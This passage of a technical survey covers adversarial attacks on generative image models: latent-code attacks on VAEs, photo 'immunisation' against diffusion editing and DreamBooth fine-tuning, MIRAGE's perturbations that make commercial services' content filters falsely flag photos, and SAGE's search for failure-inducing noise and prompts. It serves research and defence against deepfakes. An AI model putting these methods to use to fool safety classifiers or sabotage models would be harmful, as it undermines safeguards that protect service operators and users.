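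One test on CelebA used an ordinary pretrained VAE with 200-entry codes. A separate classifier gave the added smiles an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of real smiles. For faces without a smile, the averages were 0.95 for altered faces and 0.85 for reconstructions. The attack worked, but the altered faces fit their class suspiciously well.

Creswell and colleagues also calculated how likely a check against the prior would be to catch a change to one entry. A genuine entry falls outside ±2.807 with a probability of 0.5%. Adding 1 to the entry raises that probability to 4%, adding 2 raises it to 20%, and adding 5 to 98%.

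Lu and Chen, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, call their 2023 work the first study of the subject. LatentPoison came earlier, but theirs is broader and sets a hard limit on the change. They define an adversarial latent code z* for an original code z₀ as

```
untargeted:   z* maximises D( f_dec(z), f_dec(z₀) )   subject to   d(z, z₀) ≤ ε
targeted:     z* minimises D( f_dec(z), x_target )    subject to   d(z, z₀) ≤ ε
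```

D compares pictures, and d is the Euclidean distance between codes. They also count an attack as effective if it makes a batch of outputs look alike. They inferred that the pictures were less varied because the attacked codes seemed less scattered than the originals in a two-dimensional projection.

The attacks targeted three VAEs that differ in how training keeps codes close to a normal distribution. One uses the usual Kullback–Leibler term, another uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares encoded codes with random draws, and the third uses a statistic from the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality. The codes had 10 entries for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CelebA. The limit ε ranged from 0 to 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 0 to 2 for CelebA.

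The untargeted attack made reconstructions steadily worse on all three datasets as ε grew. The targeted attack was meant to produce an entirely black picture, and at ε = 1 the plain VAE's digits came out almost completely black. A code of 10 entries drawn from the prior has a typical length of about √10, or 3.2, so a change of 1 is nearly a third of that length. For faces, a change of 2 is about 18% of the typical length.

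Black is also an easy target on MNIST, where most of each picture is already black and the attacker only has to erase the strokes. Lu and Chen write that targeted attacks can certainly ruin any VAE's output given the right target and enough strength, but they tested only black. Their search was also coarse, with ten steps that each moved every entry by 1, which is at least as far as the limit allowed on the digits and clothing. A finer search might find more damaging codes.

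### One decoder with a weak and a strong direction

A decoder with a code of two numbers and a picture of two pixels is enough to produce both effects:

```
pixel 1  =  2.00·z₁ + 1.99·z₂
pixel 2  =  1.99·z₁ + 2.00·z₂
```

| Code | Length of the change | Picture | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.06), original | – | (0.239, 0.239) | – |
| (2.06, −1.94) | 2.83 | (0.259, 0.219) | 0.028 |
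| (0.16, 0.16) | 0.14 | (0.638, 0.638) | 0.56 |

Raising one entry by 2 and lowering the other by 2 changes each pixel by only about 5 of 255 grey levels, because the two effects nearly cancel. Raising both entries by 0.1 changes each pixel by 102 levels, about 20 times as much, although this change to the code is a twentieth as long. A check against the prior would be more likely to catch the harmless change, because only about 2% of genuine two-number codes lie as far from zero as (2.06, −1.94).

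This decoder stretches one direction by a factor of 3.99 and the other by a factor of 0.01. A neural decoder behaves the same way for very small steps, but its stretching factors depend on the starting code, so an attacker taking larger steps has to keep recalculating the direction.

Encoders necessarily have weak directions. If a linear encoder turns the 784 pixels of a digit into 50 numbers, there are at least 734 independent ways to change the picture without changing those numbers. This probably explains why the Type I attack on pixels could alter the input so much.

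Real generators resemble the two-number example. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how fast pictures change in each direction of the code for several GANs, including StyleGAN. The squared rates spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the fastest and slowest rates differed by a factor of roughly 300 to 100,000, compared with 399 in the example. A random direction mixes strong and weak ones and gives a moderate rate, so testing a generator with random noise would reveal neither extreme.

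They also showed pictures from four generators to 185 people. 93.5% saw a change along the ten strongest directions and 48.5% along the ten weakest, even though the steps in the strong directions were 5 to 10 times smaller. The directions stayed fairly similar from one code to another. If VAEs behave the same way, this similarity could be why a single vector worked on most faces in LatentPoison.

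In a VAE, the strong and weak directions may line up with single entries of the code. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) shows that ordinary VAE training pushes the entries' effects on the picture towards right angles with each other. If so, an attacker would need to change only the few entries that affect the picture most.

### Does a noisy encoder help?

Lu and Chen found that the decoder of a deterministic autoencoder resists attacks on the code better than a VAE's decoder, which is surprising because a VAE's decoder trains on noisy codes. They compared the VAEs trained with MMD and Shapiro-Wilk with deterministic versions of the same networks, using two measures of picture similarity and the black target. They scored robustness as the area between a fixed limit and the curve of similarity against attack strength, where a larger area is better. The deterministic model scored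 higher in all 12 comparisons, by 11–14% on MNIST, by up to 6% on Fashion-MNIST and by about 1% or less on CelebA.

These margins are small compared with an unexplained difference within the paper. For the same target and limits on MNIST, one of the scores is 0.305 for the MMD model and 0.514 for the Shapiro-Wilk model in an earlier table, but 0.183 for both in the comparison with deterministic models. If the models were retrained for that comparison, chance differences between training runs could affect the scores far more than the type of encoder does.

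The scale of the codes is another problem. Suppose an encoder multiplies all its codes by ten and the decoder first divides them by ten. The reconstructions are the same, but an attack with a fixed ε can move the rescaled codes only a tenth as far. The training losses should limit this scaling, but the standard Shapiro-Wilk statistic ignores scale, and Lu and Chen don't report the spread of the codes. Dividing ε by that spread would make the comparison fairer.

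### Separate meanings and fragile codes

Lu and Chen also suggest a trade-off between robustness and disentanglement, meaning that each entry of the code controls one recognisable feature. They varied the weight β on the total correlation penalty and attacked the models on MNIST. Raising β from 1 to 50 lowered the robustness score by 14% on one similarity measure and 12% on another, with most of the drop above β = 10. A third measure showed no steady trend. They didn't measure disentanglement itself, so the results only show how robustness changed with β.

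For altered pictures, a larger β has the opposite effect, as the experiments in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* showed. Khan and Storkey (2022) found the same in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*.

The two results are compatible. The less sensitive encoder that protects against altered pictures may also place the codes of different pictures closer together. The decoder would then have to produce equally different pictures from more similar codes, which would help someone who attacks the code directly. None of these papers tests this explanation.

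### Training the decoder on altered codes

Lu and Chen tried the obvious remedy, adversarial training. After each normal training step, they searched for codes that spoiled the current batch of reconstructions, then adjusted only the decoder so that it reproduced the original pictures from those codes. They used a limit of ε = 0.05.

The resulting model resisted attacks much better than an ordinary one by one similarity measure. By the other, it did better against weak attacks but worse against strong ones. Lu and Chen attribute the worse results to the small limit used in training, since the strongest test attacks were far larger. They suspect that raising the limit would trade variety for robustness, because a decoder that draws the same picture from a wider range of codes has less room for different pictures. At the extreme, it would draw the same picture for every code and be as useless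 as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

### What the attacker has to control

An attacker running a Type I attack on a VAE must supply the encoder's input image and needs the model's gradients. The attack matters only if someone relies on the output matching the input and no one rejects the input for looking meaningless. An attacker targeting StyleGAN must set the intermediate vector.

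To make small changes to the code, an attacker needs access to it between the encoder and the decoder, such as in a stored file or a communication channel. Lu and Chen assume that the attacker can read and change codes and see the decoder's outputs, but doesn't know its structure. Their search uses gradients, though, which an attacker without the decoder's parameters could estimate by changing one entry of the code at a time. This takes about 11 decodings per step for their digit model and 129 for their face model.

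An attacker who can overwrite a code freely doesn't need a small change, because they can substitute the code of any other picture. The limit ε matters when something restricts the attacker, such as a check on incoming codes or a radio link where the attacker can only add a weak signal to the sender's. A digital signature on a stored or transmitted code would expose any change, however small, but it would not help against a Type I attack, in which the sender encodes and signs the attacker's picture.

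## Photographs altered so that AI editing of them fails

Someone who posts a photograph online can alter it beforehand so that AI edits of it come out badly. Researchers call this alteration immunisation. The owner has no access to the latent code that an editing program will later compute from the photograph, so they alter the photograph itself. This is an evasion attack with the usual roles reversed, since the "attacker" is the owner and the person running the model means harm, perhaps by putting the owner into a faked scene.

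Any visibly bad edit is enough for the photograph's owner. But the owner has to choose the alteration without knowing which model or instruction the person editing it will use, and can't replace copies that strangers have already saved.

### Disrupting image-translation GANs

The idea is older than diffusion editors. Yeh, Chen and colleagues wrote *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (2020) in response to DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed people into realistic nudes. The program had disappeared from the internet, but they pointed out that anyone could build another from image-translation networks such as CycleGAN and pix2pixHD. *OGAN* (2020), a paper on face swapping, describes the "distorting attack" that they and another group proposed, which alters a photograph to move the network's output as far as possible from its output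 for the original.

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, write the objective as

```
maximise   L( G(x + η), r )    subject to   ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε,     with r = G(x)
```

Here G is the translation network, L is the squared difference between two pictures, and ‖η‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The owner can also choose another picture as r and minimise the output's distance from it. But in tests with repeated gradient steps, pulling the output towards black, white or random noise distorted it much less than pushing it away from G(x).

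Ruiz and colleagues counted a disruption as successful if the mean squared difference between the outputs for the original and altered photographs was at least 0.05, because the distortion was very noticeable from that point on. Some of their average differences are larger than 1, so the pixel values probably ran from −1 to 1. On that scale, the threshold is a typical difference of nearly 30 of the 255 grey levels in the output, and their usual limit of ε = 0.05 allows each pixel value in the photograph to change by up to about 6 levels.

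With 20 steps, the attack disrupted every test output from StarGAN, which changes features such as hair colour and age, and from pix2pixHD and CycleGAN, which were translating street scenes, horses and landscapes. It disrupted only 35% of outputs from GANimation, which changes facial expressions, but 94% when the researchers doubled ε.

The owner of a photograph doesn't know whether someone will use GANimation to add a smile or close the eyes, so the alteration may be computed for the wrong facial movement. In a longer search, alterations computed for the wrong movement succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 69% for the right one. Ruiz and colleagues then cycled through all 80 movements, one per gradient step, and succeeded 76% of the time. They don't explain why this worked better than computing the alteration for the right movement.

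They also attacked StarGAN's inner layers, using a method adapted from Kos and colleagues' latent attack. Attacking the best layer gave a squared difference of 0.82, compared with 1.37 for attacking the output image. Training StarGAN on altered photographs didn't protect it much, and a strong attack still disrupted its outputs 88% of the time.

A distorted fake can still circulate. *DeepFake Disrupter* (2022) reports that outputs that look unnatural to people can still get past automatic deepfake detectors. A photograph's owner might therefore prefer a nullifying attack, which makes the network return the photograph unchanged. Ruiz and colleagues tried this on GANimation. An ordinary edit changed the photograph by a squared difference of 0.0215, but after the attack the change was below 0.0001, even when the owner didn't know the editing instruction.

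### Two attacks on a diffusion editor

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, extended the idea to diffusion models. Their software, PhotoGuard, protects photographs against Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent diffusion model whose parameters are public. It offers two attacks:

```
encoder attack:     minimise  ‖ E(x + δ) − z_target ‖²      subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255
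diffusion attack:   minimise  ‖ f(x + δ) − x_target ‖²      subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255
```

E is the encoder and f is the whole editor, from the photograph to the finished edit. In the encoder attack, z_target can be the code of a plain grey picture, so this is the latent attack on VAEs with a hard limit on how much the photograph can change. The editor then works from a code that has little to do with the photograph.

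The encoder attack does not interfere with the prompt. In one example, the researchers edited a photograph of two men watching tennis, using the prompt "two men in a wedding". With the encoder attack, the edited picture still showed two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. The diffusion attack targets the finished picture, so it also has to overcome the prompt. With this attack, the edited picture did not show the suits.

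The limit lets each pixel value change by at most 16 of 255 levels. Salman and colleagues chose it to be large enough to disrupt the edit but too small for people to notice. The search takes 200 steps of at most 2 levels each. As printed, their algorithm subtracts the whole perturbation again from the already altered picture at every step. That would soon exceed the limit, but it must be a mistake in the printed version.

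The changes to these photographs are smaller than those Kos and colleagues needed for handwritten digits, which averaged about 27 levels per pixel. The comparison is loose because the pictures and models are so different. The aims also differ, since the altered photograph's code only has to move far enough to spoil the edit and doesn't have to reach the grey target.

The diffusion attack needs much more memory because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The full computation didn't fit on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers computed the gradient through only a few steps.

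### Different edits and failed edits

To measure the effect, Salman and colleagues made the same 60 edits to original and altered photographs, then compared the results. The structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical pictures. The typical pixel difference in the table is an approximate conversion of their average peak signal-to-noise ratios. The FID compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is 0 if those statistics match.

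| Alteration to the photograph | SSIM between the edits | Typical pixel difference, in grey levels | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 0.75 | 28 | 83 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 | 46 | 131 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.50 | 53 | 168 |

Both attacks changed the edits more than random noise did, and the diffusion attack changed them most. But edits made after adding random noise typically differed from the ordinary ones by 28 grey levels, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of them as "almost identical". That difference nearly meets the threshold that Ruiz and colleagues used for successful disruption of GANs.

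The numbers also measure only how much an edit differs from the edit of the original photograph, so a different but equally convincing fake would count as a success, even though it wouldn't help the owner. Salman and colleagues partly address this by using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the edits with their prompts. The match got worse after the diffusion attack. They judged realism by looking at examples, in which the altered photographs did produce obviously bad edits.

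Another limitation is how the researchers chose the random seed, which sets the starting noise. For each photograph, they looked for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original and reused it for the altered version. This is a fair way to show that the alteration caused the failure, but it doesn't measure how often the edit would fail with other seeds.

### Attacking attention and noise prediction

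A defence from December 2025 attacks two other parts of the editor. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, start from the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of an instruction to places in the picture. If the instruction is "make the grass purple", these layers produce a map with high values where the grass is. The method, called DANP, tries to move the attention somewhere else:

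1. Add noise to the original and the altered photograph, as the diffusion process would, at ten different noise levels.
2. At each level, average the attention maps for the altered photograph and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.
3. Divide the map into a relevant and an irrelevant region. The program chooses the dividing value automatically, by maximising the combined entropy of the two groups of values.
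4. Change the photograph slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, and bring it back within the limit if necessary.

The loss has two parts:

```
L_attention  =  ‖ A ⊙ M ‖²  −  λ₁ · ‖ A ⊙ (1 − M) ‖²
L_noise      =  − ‖ ε_θ(x_t) − ε_θ(x_t, altered) ‖²
total        =  L_attention  +  λ₂ · L_noise
```

A is the attention map, M is 1 in the relevant region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Lowering L_attention weakens attention where the edit belongs and strengthens it everywhere else. Lowering L_noise drives apart the network's noise estimates for the original and altered photographs, which disturbs the denoising itself. (The paper's abstract describes this part as a comparison with the noise that was added, but the formula and the algorithm both compare two estimates.)

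The limit was 0.03 of the pixel range, about 8 grey levels, which is half of what Salman and colleagues allowed. The search took 100 steps of about four seconds each, so protecting one photograph took around seven minutes.

Zhang and colleagues tested three open editors on 200 pictures. They computed each picture's alteration for one known instruction, then tested it with that instruction and five new ones. The table gives the LPIPS between the edit of the altered picture and the edit of the original. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and a higher value means a larger difference. In each cell, the first figure is for the known instruction and the second is for the new ones.

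| Method | InstructPix2Pix | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HQ-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANP | 0.486 / 0.465 | 0.622 / 0.549 | 0.717 / 0.685 |
| Best earlier method in each test | 0.479 / 0.450 | 0.582 / 0.532 | 0.696 / 0.671 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.465 / 0.449 | 0.582 / 0.514 | 0.677 / 0.666 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.423 / 0.437 | 0.547 / 0.519 | 0.661 / 0.664 |
| EditShield | 0.315 / 0.382 | 0.470 / 0.467 | 0.608 / 0.667 |

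DANP has the highest score in every test, but some of its leads are very small. The paper claims that DANP's lead on Stable Diffusion widened with new instructions, but it shrank from 0.040 to 0.018. Most of the benefit comes from the attention part. On InstructPix2Pix with the known instruction, that part alone scored 0.482 and the noise part alone scored 0.451. Combining them added only 0.004 to the higher score.

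Here PhotoGuard's encoder attack did better than its diffusion attack in five of the six comparisons, the reverse of what Salman and colleagues found. The tighter limit and shorter search may have hurt the diffusion attack more because its optimisation problem is harder, and the editing models also differed. The attack that takes more compute doesn't necessarily protect a photograph better.

The HQ-Edit results are the least convincing. EditShield changed these pictures by only about one grey level on average, yet with new instructions it scored the same as PhotoGuard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HQ-Edit is unusually easy to attack. Alternatively, its output may change a lot after any change to the input, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of protection. A comparison with random noise, like the one Salman and colleagues made, would help decide between these explanations,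 but the paper doesn't include one.

In one published example, an instruction to make the grass purple turned the whole DANP-protected picture purple. In another, the instruction was to turn the clouds into a storm, but the sea became a field and a boat vanished. The purple picture is obviously broken, but the stormy one may not look wrong to someone who never saw the original and doesn't know a boat is missing.

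### Fine-tuning on someone's photographs

AI editing needs one photograph and leaves the model unchanged, whereas personalisation changes the model. DreamBooth, the best-known method, trains an existing diffusion model a little further on a few photographs of one person. The resulting model can draw that person in any scene the user describes.

*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) describes adding subtle noise to a person's photographs so that any DreamBooth model trained on them will produce poor pictures of that person. This is technically poisoning rather than evasion, because the altered photographs are training data. But the method for finding the noise is much the same as in evasion attacks, and a person who fears faked pictures has reason to want protection against both editing and training.

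Fine-tuning makes the search harder because the model changes as it trains. An alteration that disrupts the original model may have less effect on the model a few hundred training steps later. One solution is to train the model during the search. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, do this with only part of the network. Stable Diffusion's denoising network first compresses its input to a small middle block and then expands it again. The features in that block, known as the h-space, represent high-level properties of the picture, such as the appearance of a face. Their method, HAAD, makes two updates in each of 250 rounds:

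```
W  ←  W − l · ∇_W L                              (the middle block learns the altered photograph)
δ  ←  clip( δ + α · sign(∇_x L), −η, +η )        (the alteration makes it harder to learn)
```

W stands for the parameters of the middle block, L is the usual diffusion training loss, and l and α are step sizes. The limit η is 4/255, a quarter of PhotoGuard's. A cheaper variant, HAAD-KV, updates only the "key" and "value" parameters in the block's cross-attention layer, which determine how a prompt affects the picture. That is 5.2 million parameters instead of 97 million, or about 5%. (The paper's text gives 0.05%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

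Xu and colleagues tested HAAD-KV on 200 photographs of ten celebrities, using two fine-tuning methods. They used an identity score to measure how closely the generated faces matched the real person, and a separate program to check whether a face could be detected in each picture.

| Fine-tuning method | Identity score, clean photographs | Identity score, HAAD-KV | No face detected, clean photographs | No face detected, HAAD-KV |
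|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth with LoRA, a cheaper form of training | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.5% | 18.5% |

These results were the best or equal best of the six methods tested, but they are modest. The likeness weakened but did not disappear, and more than four in five pictures still contained a detectable face. With DreamBooth, an earlier method called AdvDM raised the identity score to 0.76, so at this limit a protective alteration can apparently make the fakes better. The researchers also tested their own alterations against SDEdit, an ordinary diffusion editor, where similarity to the source photographs fell only from 79.3 to 75.6.

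The person doing the fine-tuning can also mix in photographs that the owner never altered. The Anti-DreamBooth paper tested this with sets of four. The protection still worked when two of the four were clean, but it weakened as the number of clean photographs rose. Most people who start protecting their pictures today have probably posted unprotected ones for years. The paper argues that this could be prevented if all social networks adopted the system, with support from lawmakers. That would help with new photographs but not with those already in circulation.

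### The commercial editors of 2026

Nearly all of these tests used open models, and the photograph's owner computed the alteration from the editor's parameters. The most capable editors are commercial services whose parameters are secret. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier protections on three of them in June 2026: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine.

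The researchers used 148 photographs, 48 of them from a collection of pictures of people, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. They computed most of the alterations on FLUX.2 Klein, an open editor, and their examples show that these alterations spoiled edits made with FLUX itself. TDAE and BlurGuard are newer methods designed specifically to work on other models as well. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the commercial editor failed.

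| Protection | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| BlurGuard | 9.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| TDAE | 14.2 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| MIRAGE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |

For the first four rows, a Gemini model judged whether the edit had failed. An edit of a general photograph failed if it ignored part of the instruction, changed something it shouldn't have, or lowered the quality. An edit of a person failed if the output no longer seemed to show the same person. AI editors make such mistakes with unaltered photographs too, and the researchers don't report how often. The true effect of the older protections could therefore be even smaller than these percentages, perhaps zero.

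In theory, an owner without the model's parameters could send the service many slightly different versions of a photograph and learn from the results how to alter it. Nasery and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of requests and costs more than $50 per photograph. At 15 to 30 seconds per request, a thousand requests would take about four to eight hours, and the owner would have to repeat this for every service.

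### Refusal instead of a bad edit

Commercial services check uploaded pictures for forbidden content, such as explicit sexual images, and refuse to edit any picture that contains it. Nasery and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, targets this check rather than the editing model. It alters a photograph so that the check wrongly finds forbidden content.

The filters are also secret, so the researchers used eight open models as substitutes. Seven of them turn a picture into an embedding, a vector that reflects its content. The search moves the embeddings of the whole photograph and of small patches of it closer to those of a few explicit pictures and descriptions. The eighth is a moderation model that scores pictures for explicit content, and the search is designed to raise that score. The process takes about 15 minutes per photograph on one graphics processor.

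The resulting alteration often fooled all three commercial filters. With a change of 16/255, all three services refused to edit every one of the 48 photographs of people. If those photographs gave the same results in the main test, Gemini must have edited about 17 of the other 100. Refusal rates for people fell with smaller changes, to 90% for GPT-Image, 75% for Gemini and 77% for Grok at 8/255, and to 50%, 17% and 23% at 4/255. The researchers acknowledge that larger changes leave visible traces in the photograph.

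The filter checks the photograph before any editing begins, so the alteration doesn't depend on the editing instruction. This avoids the problem that Ruiz and colleagues faced with GANimation. MIRAGE makes a classifier mislabel the photograph, and the generator never runs. It therefore isn't really an evasion attack on a generative model, though the distinction doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to prevent a fake.

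A service that refuses to edit a photograph altered with MIRAGE for a stranger will also refuse its owner. Because several classifiers mistake the photograph for explicit content, a social network's filters could also flag it and get the owner into trouble, though the paper doesn't test this. MIRAGE also doesn't protect against an open editor that runs without a filter. In a few examples, the researchers combined it with PhotoGuard's objective. The commercial services refused to edit the resulting photographs, and one open model edited them badly, but the researchers had to know which open model the other person would use.

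### Compression, resizing and later models

Photographs usually change before anyone edits them, because social networks compress and resize uploads and people take screenshots. Salman and colleagues accepted that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph might stop their alteration from working. They argued that other researchers already knew how to make perturbations survive such changes, but they didn't test this on their own method.

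The usual solution is to apply these changes at random during the search, so that an alteration scores well only if it still works after them. Ruiz and colleagues had similarly cycled through different kinds of blur. Nasery and colleagues included cropping, resizing, blurring and JPEG compression. In their tests of MIRAGE on the 48 photographs of people, the refusal rate did not fall when they compressed the photographs to JPEG quality 50, halved their size or simulated a screenshot. A simulated social media preview, with a square crop and some sharpening, lowered the rate to between 73% and 77%.

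It is harder to judge whether protection against fine-tuning survives when the altered photographs are processed. Xu and colleagues measured how bad the generated pictures looked, on a scale where higher is worse. In their main test on faces, photographs altered with HAAD-KV scored 31.8 and clean photographs scored 21.3. The altered photographs scored 29.3 after JPEG compression and 27.9 after they were shrunk to half their size and restored. Most of the effect seems to survive, but processing a photograph can itself make the generated pictures worse, which probably explains why the score rose to 33.6 after blurring. Scores for clean photographs processed in the same way would show how much of the effect is due to the alteration.

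These tests mostly cover accidental changes to a photograph. Independent studies have found that people can deliberately remove such protection, and Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a determined opponent can get around theirs too.

Differences between models are a bigger problem than compression, though alterations do carry over between closely related models. Xu and colleagues computed HAAD alterations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and tested each on all three. The scores ranged from 26.8 to 30.6, compared with 19 to 21 for clean photographs, and an alteration made for one version often worked about as well on another. On Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, they saw some damage but called the results inconclusive. The failure of the older methods on commercial editors suggests that alterations don't carry over much further.

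This problem gets worse over time, because a photograph posted today may still be online when someone edits it with a model that doesn't exist yet. Salman and colleagues point out that earlier alterations meant to protect photographs from face recognition failed against newer systems. Even an existing service can change without notice. Nasery and colleagues found that MIRAGE's success rate against Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June 2026, and they suspect unannounced updates were the cause.

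Salman and colleagues didn't think technology alone could solve this. They proposed that the companies developing the models, rather than individual users, provide the protection. A company would offer a tool for altering photographs and train each new model to react to the old alterations, in effect planting a backdoor in its own product. The protection would then last, but only against participating companies' models, so the researchers wanted policymakers to encourage or compel companies to take part.

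MIRAGE needs no such agreement. Its developers argue that filters are a more stable target than editing models because all the major services have to detect similar content. They also expect services to tolerate false alarms, since refusing a harmless edit harms a company much less than producing an illegal picture. This seems plausible for now, but it relies on the filters continuing to flag the protected photographs by mistake. A company could fix that mistake to stop annoying its customers, and photographs already online would then lose their protection.

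## Starting noise that makes a diffusion model fail

Most users of a text-to-image model never see its starting noise, because the program draws it at random from a seed. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) searched for starting noise and prompts that make the picture come out wrong. Their method, SAGE, requires access to the model's parameters, and they present it as a way to find weaknesses rather than as a practical attack. They tested it on four text-to-image diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, GLIDE and DeepFloyd) and one GAN, StyleGAN-XL.

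### Searching for bad noise

The search begins with a plain prompt, such as "A photo of a cat", and an array z of random noise. It then looks for a perturbation d that removes the cat from the picture or makes it unrecognisable:

```
start:     d  =  0
repeat:    I  =  G(z + d, prompt)
           d  =  clip( d − r · α · sign(∇_d P(I)), −1, +1 )
```

G is the diffusion model and P(I) is the combined confidence of several classifiers that the picture I shows a cat. The step size α is 0.05, and r is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape from dead ends. The search takes at most 500 steps. (Liu and colleagues write the update with a plus sign and a negative score, which comes to the same thing. Their appendix then defines the score with the opposite sign, so that the search would make the cat clearer, but this must be a slip.)

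The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every entry of the noise by the same amount, 0.025 on average. An entry that kept moving in one direction would reach the limit of 1 after about 40 steps.

### A shortcut for the gradient

Computing the gradient is the hard part. Tracing it back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, as in PhotoGuard's diffusion attack. The gradient can also vanish on the way, as it did in the autoencoders that Ramanaik and colleagues attacked.

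Liu and colleagues get around this by also adding a little of d to the half-finished picture z_t near the end of the process:

```
z_t, with shortcut  =  0.9 · z_t  +  0.1 · d
```

The gradient now runs back from the finished picture to this point, 20 steps before the end, and then goes straight to d, skipping all the earlier steps. This gradient is only an approximation, because it measures the effect of changing a half-finished picture instead of the starting noise. But it is enough to give the search a useful direction, and the program removes the shortcut before it generates the final picture from z + d.

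To check that the shortcut itself was not causing the failures, they generated 256,000 pictures with it and again without it. The classifier's top label differed in only 0.02% of the pairs.

They also tried other positions for the shortcut. When it was 40 steps before the end, the share of searches that satisfied the classifiers fell from 100% to 86%, as expected if the gradient was fading again. The share that people confirmed as real failures stayed between 69% and 78% at all six positions. With 100 searches at each position, those differences could be due to chance.

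### A failed picture or a fooled judge

The search stops when the classifiers no longer detect a cat, but the image may still show one. Kos and colleagues' classifier attack on VAEs had the same problem.

Liu and colleagues first combined three models to judge the images: a standard image classifier, an object detector and a classifier designed to handle corrupted pictures. A drastic change of style could still cause all three to miss an object, so they trained a fourth classifier on edge maps, which keep an object's shape but lose its colour and texture. In 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding this classifier raised the number of real failures found from 13 to 31.

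That still left nine searches without a real failure, so people had to check the pictures. Seven students rated them, with three scoring each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. An average below 3 counted as a failure. The scores were fairly consistent. For 76% of the pictures, at least two raters gave the same score and the third was within one point of it.

The classifiers also miss real failures. With "A cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. In tests of two versions of this prompt, people rejected 97% and 95% of the pictures, but the classifiers rejected only 38% and 6%, presumably because the classifiers detected a cat.

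The table shows the results of the noise search for 20 common objects, with each experiment repeated 512 times. The standard search uses ordinary projected gradient descent, which traces the gradient through the whole process.

| Model | Search | Failed according to classifiers | Failed according to people | Noise flagged as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Standard | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
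| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Standard | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the standard search produced a real failure from normal-looking noise in about 3% of runs. The same calculation for SAGE gives about 70%, assuming abnormal noise was equally common among real and false failures.

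It isn't clear why the standard search did so badly. It satisfied the classifiers in 64% of runs, but about four in five of those pictures still showed the object. Vanishing gradients would explain a failure to satisfy the classifiers, but not these false successes. Liu and colleagues also had to run the search in half precision so that it would fit on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Half precision can round very small gradients to zero, so the comparison may make the standard search look worse than it is.

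### Distorted pictures and missing objects

SAGE found two kinds of starting noise that make a diffusion model fail. Liu and colleagues call them type 1 and type 2, which are unrelated to type I and type II errors in statistics.

Type-1 noise produces a distorted picture in which a person can't recognise anything. The same noise also spoils pictures made from other prompts. When the researchers gave the search a target class, it could find pictures that were meaningless to people but that classifiers confidently assigned to the target. One had a white texture with black spots, which may be the features the classifiers use to identify a Dalmatian.

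Type-2 noise produces a natural-looking picture with the right sort of background but without the object. It is harder to find: the researchers had to add another classifier that tells natural pictures from distorted ones, and even for five objects they had chosen as fragile, such as an umbrella and a unicycle, the search succeeded in only 32% of runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Most of the successes in the main test, which had a success rate of 100%, were therefore probably distorted pictures.

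Type-2 failures may be more worrying in practice. A program that generates thousands of pictures for a catalogue or a training set could easily filter out smears, but it might keep a picture of an empty beach that should have had an umbrella.

### The cat that vanished

The other two kinds of failure come from the text, and the noise can be any random draw.

SAGE builds bad prompts one word at a time. A language model suggests at least 100 possible next words. SAGE then searches for a vector that hides the object from the classifiers while staying close to the vectors of the suggested words. It adds the real word nearest to that vector to the prompt. At each step, it also optimises a second vector for the word after next, because a harmless word can lead to a harmful one. It stops after ten words or at the end of a sentence.

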